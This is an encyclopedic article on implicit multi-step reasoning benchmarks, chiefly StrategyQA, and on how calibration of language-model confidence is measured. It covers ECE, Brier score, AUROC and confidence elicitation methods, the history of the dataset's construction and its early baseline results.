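# Implicit multi-step reasoning benchmarks as tests of calibrated confidence in language models

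## What calibrated confidence is and how it is scored

Implicit multi-step reasoning benchmarks are sets of questions whose answers require several reasoning steps that the questions do not state. Researchers built them to learn whether a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, could supply the missing steps. They later used the same questions to check whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often the answers are right. Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that comes with an answer. It is calibrated if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those given with 60% confidence are right, and so on.

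The best-known question of this kind is the title of *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 similar yes/no questions. The paper compares it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?". Both questions take the same three steps to answer: find when Aristotle lived, find when the laptop appeared, and compare the dates. The longer question almost states these steps, but the shorter one doesn't mention time, so whoever answers it has to think of comparing dates. A decomposition is an ordered list of single-step questions that together answer the original, and a hop is a step that looks up a fact for a later step to use.

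Geva and colleagues admit that implicit questions are hard to define precisely, and offer a rule of thumb. A question is explicit if its decomposition can be written using only words from the question, their inflections and function words, and implicit if the decomposition needs new content words. "Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire?" takes two steps but is explicit, because its wording contains both. The rule has to be limited to decompositions that someone could actually carry out. One could decompose the Aristotle question in its own words, by listing the items Aristotle used and checking the list for a laptop, but no encyclopedia has such a list. The question is implicit because any workable decomposition needs new content words.

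A model may have learned every fact that the Aristotle question needs and still get it wrong. Aristotle and laptops both appear in text about writing and study, and a model that answers from such associations never considers the dates. Its confidence may stay high, because the association may be strong and the model never took the step that would have contradicted it. This mechanism is a conjecture, but researchers have documented related failures. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found that language models working through several arithmetic steps without writing them down rely on shortcuts, which fail when a variable is the number to subtract. Earlier work also found confident errors. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) gave the model T5 a multiple-choice question about which process produces oxygen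 and sugar. T5 assigned a probability of 1.00 to respiration and 0.00 to photosynthesis, the correct answer.

The word "implicit" has a second use in this literature, where it describes how a model reasons. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define implicit reasoning as a process in which the model passes through a sequence of internal states and then outputs only the answer. They contrast this with a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers. Their definition applies whether or not the question states the steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) examines whether a model can answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the father of A?", which states both hops, without writing anything in between. So a test can require unwritten reasoning on an explicit question, and a model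 can answer the Aristotle question with a long chain of thought. Below, "implicit" describes only questions, and "unwritten reasoning" means reasoning that the model does not write out.

### Calibration, and the diagram that shows it

The formal definition now in use for language models comes from work on classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

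$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test can establish that a model is perfectly calibrated, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. A test set may hold only one answer at 0.83, and that answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers.

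A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every bar ends on the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal show overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and bars above it show underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image classifiers. The bars for a small network from 1998 stayed close to the diagonal, while those for a 110-layer network from 2016 fell well below it, even though the newer network was more accurate. The plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, as they also point out, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only three answers out of a thousand.

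Expected calibration error, or ECE, repairs that omission by weighting each bin's gap by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. An ECE of 0 means that confidence equals accuracy in every bin. An ECE of 0.15 means that they differ by 15 percentage points on average, but it doesn't indicate which is higher.

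ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable, because papers bin answers differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers rather than equal widths, and other papers use fifteen bins. On small test sets, chance alone also raises ECE above zero.

A model can have a low ECE and still be badly miscalibrated on some of the questions. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give an example with four question-answer pairs, all at confidence 0.8. Their true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the model counts as perfectly calibrated. But if the pairs are split into two topics, those on one topic are right 65% of the time and those on the other 95% of the time. The model is overconfident for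 someone who asks only about the first topic. Similarly, a model with a good overall ECE on a test that mixes implicit and explicit questions could still be overconfident on the implicit ones, which only scoring them separately would show.

### Two models with the same accuracy and the same ECE

A larger problem with ECE is that a useless system can score perfectly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses yes/no answers at random and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Two other scores detect this problem.

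The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The random guesser scores 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as the chance level for questions with two options.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

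$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\,\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different quantity. It is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered when the model skips those with the lowest confidence.

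For example, two models might each answer ten yes/no questions and get nine right. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 100% confidence in eight answers, all of them correct, and 50% in the other two, one of which is correct.

Both models have an ECE of zero. Model A has one occupied bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9. Model B has two occupied bins, and confidence equals accuracy in each.

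The two models have different Brier scores. Model A scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ on each of its nine right answers and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ on the wrong one, for a total of 0.90 and a mean of 0.09. Model B scores 0 on eight answers and 0.25 on each of the other two, so its mean is 0.05. The gap is larger in AUROC. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its right answers all tie with its wrong one and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has one wrong answer, at 50% confidence. Eight of its nine right answers rank above it and one ties with it, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

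The opposite case exists as well. Let a Model C give 60% on nine right answers and 50% on its single wrong one.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| B | 100% on eight (all right), 50% on two (one right) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| C | 60% on nine (all right), 50% on one (wrong) | 0.41 | 0.169 | 1 |

Model C ranks its answers perfectly but has by far the worst ECE and Brier score of the three. Its fault is still easier to fix than Model A's, because raising every 60% toward 100% removes nearly all of the error. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction of this sort, was surprisingly effective for image and text classifiers. Rescaling can't help Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. A person who can check two of the ten answers by hand can use Model B's confidences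 to choose which two, but not Model A's.

The Brier score responds to both faults because it is the sum of two parts. When all answers in a group share one confidence value, the group's average penalty equals $(\text{conf} - \text{acc})^2 + \text{acc}(1 - \text{acc})$. The first term measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as a model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For Model A, the first term is zero, so its whole score comes from the second, $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Because the two terms are added together, a Brier score alone does not show which fault produced it.

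Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones are therefore different abilities. Two studies show this in real models, though neither used implicit questions. *System Switch* (2026) tested decision models on 600 multiple-choice questions. Five models with no training for the task had similar accuracies, from 0.54 to 0.60, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The two best calibrated, each with an ECE of 0.10, ranked only in the middle by AUROC. Some of the spread in AUROC came from the order of the options, since it narrowed when the experimenters shuffled them. In a related result, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers and found that more worked examples in the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

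AUROC ignores the scale of the confidence scores, so a model that is 99% confident when right and 98% when wrong still scores a perfect 1. It can also depend on very few wrong answers. Model B's 0.94 is based on just one. Some researchers also adjust for how hard the task is. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) divides meta-d′, a measure from psychology, by the model's ability on the questions themselves, so a ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reserves the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for this measure, whereas *System Switch* uses "sensitivity" for plain AUROC.

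### Where the number comes from

All of these scores are calculated from a confidence value. Language models have no single measure of confidence, so researchers obtain this value in four ways.

*Token probability* came first. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the product over the tokens of an answer is the probability of that answer. Jiang and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total for all candidate answers:

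$$P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} \mid X)}{\sum_{Y'} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

$X$ is the question, $\hat{Y}$ the chosen answer, and the sum runs over the candidates $Y'$. For a yes/no question, the score is P(yes) or P(no) divided by their sum. With this score, they applied the definition of calibration and the ECE formula used for classifiers to question answering, and found the models of 2020 poorly calibrated. They also showed how much the score depends on the answer's wording. In one question about a character's personality, the answer "devoted" received a probability of 0.04 and its near-synonym "dedicated" received 0.94. Yes/no questions mostly avoid that problem, but the text just before the answer can also affect the score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore measures the token score for the same answers with no prefix, after "Answer:" and after "Guess:".

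*P(True)* is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True". The score reflects the model's confidence that the answer is correct, rather than the probability of its exact wording. They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming tasks, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The results were well calibrated when the prompt contained examples and less so without them. Showing the model several of its other attempts before the question helped further.

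*Stated confidence* is a probability or phrase that the model writes out, such as "85%" or "highly likely". Tian and colleagues made it a standard method for chat models, which developers fine-tune on human preferences and often release without access to token probabilities. Some of their prompts asked for an answer and a probability together, and others asked for the probability in a second turn. They used a survey of 123 people to convert phrases into numbers. With ChatGPT on TriviaQA, plain stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for a score based on the model's own answer probabilities. TriviaQA covers general trivia, so this result alone does not show that the same holds for implicit questions. Stated probabilities also tend to cluster on round values, as the Jevals developers noted, and this produces many ties.

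*Answer agreement* needs nothing but repetition. One puts the question to the model $K$ times, with some randomness in its output, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it as

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}],$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$ and $\hat{a}$ is the majority answer. The score moves in steps of $1/K$, and with one sample it is always 1. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC to ECE for this reason among others: neither an agreement share nor a self-reported percentage has a scale that anyone has reason to trust as a probability. The same choice also means that their results describe ranking and leave calibration unmeasured.

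These methods overlap more than their names suggest. For example, the "label probability" that Tian and colleagues compared with stated confidence measures answer agreement over ten samples. They used this measure because they could not obtain token probabilities.

Answer agreement can miss errors on implicit questions. A model that overlooks the comparison of dates in one sample may well overlook it in all ten, and ten identical wrong answers look like certainty. P(True) and stated confidence could do better if the second look prompts the model to take the missing step, but it may not.

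### Why confidence in a yes/no answer should not fall below 50%

StrategyQA contains only yes/no questions, so a model's confidence in its answer should be at least 0.5. Let $q$ be the model's probability that the answer is yes. If its probabilities sum to 1, the probability of no is $1-q$, and a model that gives the likelier answer has confidence $\max(q, 1-q)$. Answering "yes" with 30% confidence implies that "no" is 70% likely, so the model should have answered "no". Confidence measured by answer agreement is always at least 0.5, because the more common of two answers makes up at least half the samples.

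The argument has two premises. The first is that the model picks the likelier answer. Kadavath and colleagues instead drew answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, and an answer drawn that way can deserve a P(True) of 20% without contradiction. The second premise is that the model's probabilities for logically related statements are coherent, meaning that they fit together, but models often fall short of this. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and, separately, whether the label did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When the researchers read them from the first token of the reply, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For stated probabilities, the average difference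 was 0.122, and both probabilities fell on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs. The questions covered textual inference and medical abstracts, and the model's written reasoning was switched off. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 passed the two-way test almost perfectly.

Coherence is a separate requirement from calibration. A model could incoherently assign 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation, yet still be right 70% of the time on claims worded the first way. Incoherence complicates the scoring of yes/no answers because a "yes" at 30% confidence can be scored as it stands or converted to a "no" at 70%. The choice affects both accuracy and ECE.

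## How StrategyQA was built to leave the reasoning steps unstated, 2018 to 2021

Before StrategyQA, most multi-step question sets spelled out their steps because of how researchers collected the questions. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gathered about 113,000 questions from paid online crowd workers. Each worker saw two Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. Usually, one paragraph linked to the article that the other came from. A typical question from such a pair is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" To answer it, one finds that the singer is Thom Yorke and then looks up his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two steps, or hops. The question describes both hops but doesn't name him.

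Yang and colleagues gave workers linked pairs of paragraphs because, when they tried arbitrary paragraphs, most sets did not lend themselves to a meaningful multi-step question. But workers who can see the source text tend to reuse its words, and those words can lead a model straight to the sentence that contains the answer. Geva and colleagues later blamed this way of collecting questions for limiting creativity and allowing shortcuts.

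### How models skipped the steps

In the standard HotpotQA test, a model receives ten paragraphs: the two that the worker saw, known as gold paragraphs, and eight distractors with similar wording. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) discusses a question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The model is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, first. But only one of the paragraphs mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can match those words without identifying the father. Of 50 bridge questions that Jiang and Bansal sampled, 26 allowed a shortcut like this.

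They then tested whether models used it. The answer to one question was Mumbai, where a company had its headquarters. They copied the paragraph about the company, changing the company's name and replacing Mumbai with Delhi. This decoy matched the last hop of the question but not the first, so the correct answer was still Mumbai. With such decoys in the context, a strong model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Training on decoys raised it to 37.7%.

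Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not connect paragraphs. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, to read each paragraph separately, and took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67 on F1, which measures the word overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system they list from the public leaderboard scored just under 70.

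People could skip steps too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when Min and colleagues hid one of the two gold paragraphs. The team then reviewed 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required more than one hop. Another 35 had weak distractors. For instance, one question asks for the former name of an animal that a nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. In 26 more, part of the question was enough to answer it. Stronger distractors helped only partly. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that misled their model, its F1 dropped to 47, but retraining on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.

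The single-paragraph model did worse on HotpotQA's comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" On those that needed facts about both items, it did little better than chance. The last step in answering the Aristotle question is also a comparison.

When a dataset has few possible answers, a model can also score well without the intended reasoning. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, studied WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset whose questions should require several documents to answer. A model that saw only the question and the options, without the documents, chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. One likely reason is that the question often reveals the type of answer needed, and few options are of that type. When Chen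 and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a ten-option test, the model without documents got 68% right. They advised anyone who builds a multiple-choice dataset to run this check, and a yes/no dataset is multiple choice with two options.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) uses the general term *disconnected reasoning* for these failures, in which a model does not use one supporting fact to select and use the other. To test for it, researchers run the model twice, each time with a different supporting fact missing, and check whether a trivial combination of the two outputs still gives the right result. If it does, the model did not need to link the facts. Such a model can be right and highly confident without taking the intended steps, so its confidence on these questions provides little evidence about its confidence in multi-step reasoning.

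One remedy was to keep the steps explicit but make them harder to skip. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a dataset in which the researchers joined single-hop questions from existing datasets, selecting pairs so that each hop depended on the one before. Geva and colleagues instead removed the steps from the wording of the questions.

### Four requirements for a question

StrategyQA's questions were meant to be multi-step, feasible, implicit and definite. A multi-step question needs at least two steps, each of which is either a question that a short passage can answer or a logical operation on earlier answers. A question is feasible if Wikipedia has the evidence for every step. "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?" is feasible because Wikipedia includes the facts that a cyclops has one eye and that a monocle is used on one eye at a time. Whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune, a brand of music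 player, is not feasible because answering it would require searching his belongings rather than Wikipedia.

Definite questions have a clear answer, or at least a very likely one. This rules out asking whether a hamburger is a sandwich but allows "Does wood conduct electricity?", where the answer is no, although damp wood might conduct it.

As a rule of thumb, a question is implicit if its decomposition needs content words that the question lacks. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" is not implicit, because the steps are to find how fast sharks are, find how fast crabs are and compare the two, all of which can be worded from the question itself. "Would someone with a nosebleed benefit from Coca?" is implicit, because the answer depends on coca constricting blood vessels, and the question doesn't mention constriction.

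Whether a question is implicit depends partly on the source used to answer it, as well as on its wording. Geva and colleagues list "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" as implicit because the answer comes from Antarctica's climate. But one could also decompose the question using its own wording, by looking up how many watermelons each place grows and comparing the numbers. This approach fails only if Wikipedia has no figure for Antarctica.

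Geva and colleagues deliberately restricted answers to yes or no so that all the difficulty could lie in the questions. The drawback is that random guessing gets about half of them right.

### Writing a question from a single term

The pipeline hid the evidence from workers so that they would not borrow its wording. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, received the title of a popular Wikipedia page, a one-line description and a required answer, yes or no. The worker then wrote a question about the term that had this answer, and could use background knowledge and web searches. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, includes two questions written for the answer no. The term "Casio" led to "Can you buy Casio products at Petco?" (Petco is a chain of pet shops), and "Space Race" led to "Did the Space Race use relay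 batons?"

The researchers fixed each question's answer in advance to keep the set balanced between "yes" and "no". The more "yes" questions they already had, the less often they requested another. Workers also listed the facts behind their answer, which made them spell out their reasoning and helped guide the next worker. Simple software checked for a question mark and for signs that a question stated its reasoning steps explicitly, such as several verbs.

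Crowd workers who write many questions fall into patterns, and a model can learn the patterns instead of the task. To limit this, Geva and colleagues used 1,799 terms, allowed at most five questions on each and kept recruiting new writers. But only 29 people wrote the whole set, averaging nearly 100 questions each, and that isn't a large group for a method that relies on variety. Twenty-three people wrote the training questions and six others wrote the test questions, so a model that has picked up the training writers' habits gains little from them on the test.

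### The filter

Two groups of models then tried to answer each new question. All were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that the researchers had fine-tuned on other question sets. The first group had five models that stayed the same throughout the collection. Three saw only the question, and two also received text from a Wikipedia search. The pipeline rejected a question if at least four of these five answered it correctly. The second group started as copies of the three question-only models, but the researchers retrained them after every 1,000 questions they collected. The pipeline also rejected a question if all three models in this group answered it correctly.

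The fixed models screened out questions that were too easy from the start, while the retrained models caught habits that writers developed along the way. If writers had begun to ask about one impossible anachronism after another, all with the answer no, the retrained models could have learned the pattern and screened those questions out.

A question that three of the five fixed models answered correctly could still enter the dataset if at least one of the three retrained models got it wrong. Good questions could also be rejected by chance. If the models had guessed at random and independently of each other, at least four of the five fixed models would have been right on 6 questions in 32, and all three retrained models on one in eight. Together, the two rules would have rejected about 29% of questions, regardless of quality.

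The actual share was higher, at about 54%, with 3,305 questions rejected and 2,835 accepted. The solvers must often have agreed for reasons other than chance, because they knew the answer, the wording gave it away, or models with the same origin tend to guess alike. Geva and colleagues take the high share as a sign of how hard it is to write good implicit questions. It also means that the set over-represents questions RoBERTa got wrong, which can make similar models look more overconfident than they are on questions in general.

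### From the question to its steps and evidence

A second worker turned the question into a decomposition, a sequence of steps $\langle s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, \dots, s^{(n)} \rangle$. A step can refer to the result of an earlier one with a placeholder, such as #1, and the last step answers the original question.

One of the published examples is "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" Its decomposition has four steps:

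1. Find out which kind of battery a Prius has.
2. Find out what material #1 consists of.
3. Look up the melting point of #2.
4. Check whether the temperature in a microwave can get as high as #3.

The question mentions neither material nor temperature, so whoever answers it has to think of both. The first three steps are hops, and each depends on the one before. A model that starts with the wrong battery will look up the wrong material and then the wrong melting point, but it may still give the right yes-or-no answer.

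"Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?" has a different structure. One step is to look up the citizenship that New Mexico requires of voters, another is to look up the citizenship that Mexico requires of its president, and the last is to compare them. The two lookups are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. The question never mentions citizenship, and the word "Mexico", which appears twice, gives no clue that citizenship is what matters.

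Workers sometimes wrote explicit but useless decompositions, such as listing everything Aristotle used. To prevent this, Geva and colleagues had them name a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer to each step. The software also checked that every step except the last was used in a later one and that no step depended on itself.

Another danger was that workers, who already knew the facts, would write steps that nobody else could have thought of. A version of the task for testing language models, Hugging Face's *task168 strategyqa question decomposition*, includes examples of bad decompositions. One breaks the question of whether a suit of armor can conduct electricity into what the suit is made of and whether iron can conduct electricity. The page includes no explanation of what is wrong with this, but one fault is that the second step mentions iron instead of referring to the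 first step's answer, so only someone who already knew that answer could have written it.

Finally, three more workers independently searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. They marked a step as lacking evidence if they found nothing, and as an operation if it was purely logical. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, shows a complete record for "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" The steps are to find the sea's maximum depth, find how deep sunlight can penetrate, and check whether the first number is smaller. The question's writer had given the depths as 2,212 meters and 1,000 meters, so the answer is no. All three workers picked the same paragraph for the depth of the Black Sea. For sunlight, one picked a paragraph from the article on the deep sea, and the other two picked one from the article on the photic zone, the layer of water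 that light reaches.

Workers often disagreed like this. Pairs of workers averaged 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for pages, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices). The evidence in the dataset is therefore one good selection among several, but models lose credit for finding other paragraphs.

### What the finished set contains

Workers flagged 55 of the 2,835 questions as having a wrong answer, which left 2,780 questions that cost about $4 each. The training set has 2,290 of these and the test set has 490. Training questions average 9.6 words, compared with 13.7 in HotpotQA, and their decompositions average 2.9 steps. The wording is also more varied than in HotpotQA, with the most common three-word sequence occurring in about 1% of questions rather than 9.2%.

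The Allen Institute for AI publishes the test questions without their answers, so anyone who wants to score a model on their own machine has to use the training questions. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), for example, set aside a random tenth of them, 229 questions, as a development set. On that sample, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Two papers that report results on StrategyQA may also have used different questions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

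Geva and colleagues sorted 100 questions by the kind of knowledge that the strategy draws on. The nine most common kinds cover 70% of the sample:

| Strategy | Share of sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 13% | Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz? |
| Biological | 11% | Is a platypus immune from cholera? |
| Historical | 10% | Were mollusks an ingredient in the color purple? |
| Temporal | 10% | Did the 40th president of the United States forward lolcats to his friends? |
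| Definition | 8% | Are quadrupeds represented on Chinese calendar? |
| Cultural | 5% | Would a compass … be a bad gift for a Christmas elf? |
| Religious | 5% | Was Hillary Clinton's deputy chief of staff in 2009 baptised? |
| Entertainment | 4% | Would Garfield enjoy a trip to Italy? |
| Sports | 4% | Can Larry King's ex-wives form a water polo team? |

Comparing dates, the strategy behind the well-known Aristotle question, is used in only a tenth of the sample, so a model that learned only to compare dates would not do well. Geva and colleagues don't claim that the mix of strategies resembles that of everyday questions, and the table shows that it does not.

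### How far the questions meet the requirements

Two of the researchers independently judged 100 training questions. On average, they found that 81% were both implicit and multi-step, the kind of question the dataset is known for. Another 14.5% were explicit and multi-step, 3.5% were explicit and single-step, and 1% were implicit and single-step. The judges agreed substantially but not perfectly, about as one would expect when applying a rule of thumb. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for whether a question was implicit and 0.65 for whether it was multi-step.

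The researchers also used the web to check the recorded answers to 100 random questions. They agreed with 94 and disagreed with 2. The other 4 questions were ambiguous or had no clear answer that they could find. These are good figures for crowdsourced questions, but the researchers were more likely to agree because they had built the dataset and saw each recorded answer before judging it.

Some StrategyQA labels are debatable. In the Hugging Face copy, the answer to "Could the members of The Police perform lawful arrests?" is no, because they are musicians, not police officers. Yet according to a paragraph that a worker attached as evidence, anyone in England and Wales may arrest a person they reasonably suspect of committing a serious offence. The answer to "Is a pound sterling valuable?" is also no, on the ground that paper currency has no intrinsic value, although the question writer's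 facts include the pound's exchange rate with the dollar. A model that answers yes to either question with high confidence counts as overconfident.

A right answer can also rest on a wrong fact. One question asks whether the box office receipts of the 2017 film *Wonder Woman* would cover the cost of a Boeing 737. The writer put the plane's price at $1.6 million, but a paragraph in the same record says Lufthansa paid $67 million for 21 of them in 1965, or about $3.2 million each. The film took in more than $800 million, so the answer is yes at either price, and someone who scored only the final answer would miss the error.

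The researchers found no logical flaws in a sample of 100 decompositions, and judged that 89% reflected how a person who didn't know the answer would proceed. When two workers separately decomposed the same 50 questions, they followed the same line of reasoning for 44 of them. This agreement is reassuring because an implicit question could allow many different strategies.

The three workers together found evidence for every step of 88.3% of the questions, and at least one worker did so alone for 86.9%. Geva and colleagues examined the paragraphs that a single worker had chosen for each of 100 questions and found them sufficient for 79. They attributed 12 of the 21 failures to the search and expected Wikipedia to contain the missing evidence. They thought Wikipedia probably lacked the evidence for the other 9.

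### What the first models could do

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three other datasets, two of yes/no questions and one of numerical problems, and then on StrategyQA. They varied what the model received along with the question. "Gold" again means chosen or written by the human workers, and the last column gives the share of the gold paragraphs that appeared among the ten a search returned.

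| What the model received | Accuracy on the test set | Gold paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "no") | 53.9% | – |
| The question alone | 63.6% | – |
| Paragraphs from a search with the question | 63.6% | 17% |
| Paragraphs from a search with steps that a model wrote | 61.7% | 20% |
| Paragraphs from a search with the gold steps | 62.0% | 28% |
| Gold paragraphs | 70.7% | – |
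| Gold paragraphs and gold decomposition | 72.0% | – |
| People with access to Wikipedia (100 questions) | 87% | – |

The paper's abstract reports a best baseline of about 66%, but no model in the results table scores above 63.6% without gold annotations.

The model given only the question beat the constant "no" by almost ten points, even though the filter had been designed to remove questions that such models could answer. Some of this gain may come from facts that RoBERTa had stored and some from hints in the wording, and the experiment can't separate the two. But a RoBERTa model trained only on StrategyQA with search results, without the three other sets, scored 53.6%, no better than always answering "no". This is evidence against the hints, because the model did not learn any easy patterns that the training questions may have contained.

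Searching for evidence did not improve accuracy. The search method, BM25, ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the query, and StrategyQA's questions were designed to share few words with their evidence. This design blocks the HotpotQA shortcut, but it also makes the evidence hard for BM25 to find. Using the gold steps as queries raised the share of gold paragraphs found from 17% to 28%, which was still too few to help. People who looked for evidence themselves found 51% of the gold paragraphs, and 59% when they could see the decomposition. They missed the rest partly because other paragraphs would have served as well.

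Giving the model the gold paragraphs raised its accuracy by about seven points, so missing evidence explains part of the failure, but not most of it. Even with those paragraphs, the model got nearly 30% of the questions wrong. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as misreading the paragraphs, failure to use them correctly, or incorrect labels.

The gold decomposition added 1.3 points, or about six questions out of 490, which is not much more than the typical variation between training runs. It should have helped far more if the main difficulty were finding the strategy. Geva and colleagues see the gain as evidence that decompositions are useful, which seems generous. A separate model answered the individual steps, its answers replaced the placeholders, and RoBERTa then answered only the final step. When the researchers left the placeholders unfilled, accuracy was 65.2%, below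 the result for the gold paragraphs alone. The benefit thus depended on the intermediate answers, and any mistakes in these carried over into the final step. The experiment shows that a RoBERTa model gained little from a correct plan, but it can't show how much a better model would gain.

Models that wrote their own steps could produce a plausible plan for the wrong problem. Geva and colleagues trained BART, a model that generates text, on the decompositions and gave it the question "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?" Its output was a plan to find the maximum depth of the sea, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. The same plan would work for a question about whether sunlight reaches the bottom of the Black Sea, but lifeboats don't dive. The steps were grammatical and in a sensible order, so a reader who didn't know what a lifeboat was couldn't have spotted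 the error from their form.

Some of the researchers who designed StrategyQA answered 100 of its questions with access to Wikipedia. They could also reveal a question's decomposition, which they did 14% of the time. They got 87% right with an average of 1.25 searches, so they often relied on what they already knew. Their explanations matched the dataset's strategy in 86% of cases. Of their 13 errors, 10 came from difficulty finding evidence, 3 from ambiguous questions that could also have had the opposite answer, and none from failing to think of the missing steps. However, they knew from designing the dataset that every question had a hidden step to look for.

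## How models find the missing steps, 2021 to 2026

To answer an implicit question, a model has to choose a strategy, recall or retrieve the facts it needs, and combine them. It can fail at any one of these steps and still get the other two right. The 2021 model that planned to find out how deep a lifeboat can dive had chosen the wrong strategy, and accurate facts about lifeboats would not have helped. When asked whether sunlight reaches the deepest part of the Black Sea, a model could plan correctly but wrongly recall that the sea is 200 meters deep. It could also correctly recall the sea's depth and the depth sunlight reaches, but still answer yes because it never compared them.

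An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures. Researchers separate them by doing one part of the work for the model and measuring how much its answers improve. Geva and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa and found that providing a correct plan did little to improve its answers. Later studies repeated the experiment with much larger models.

### Naming the fact to look up

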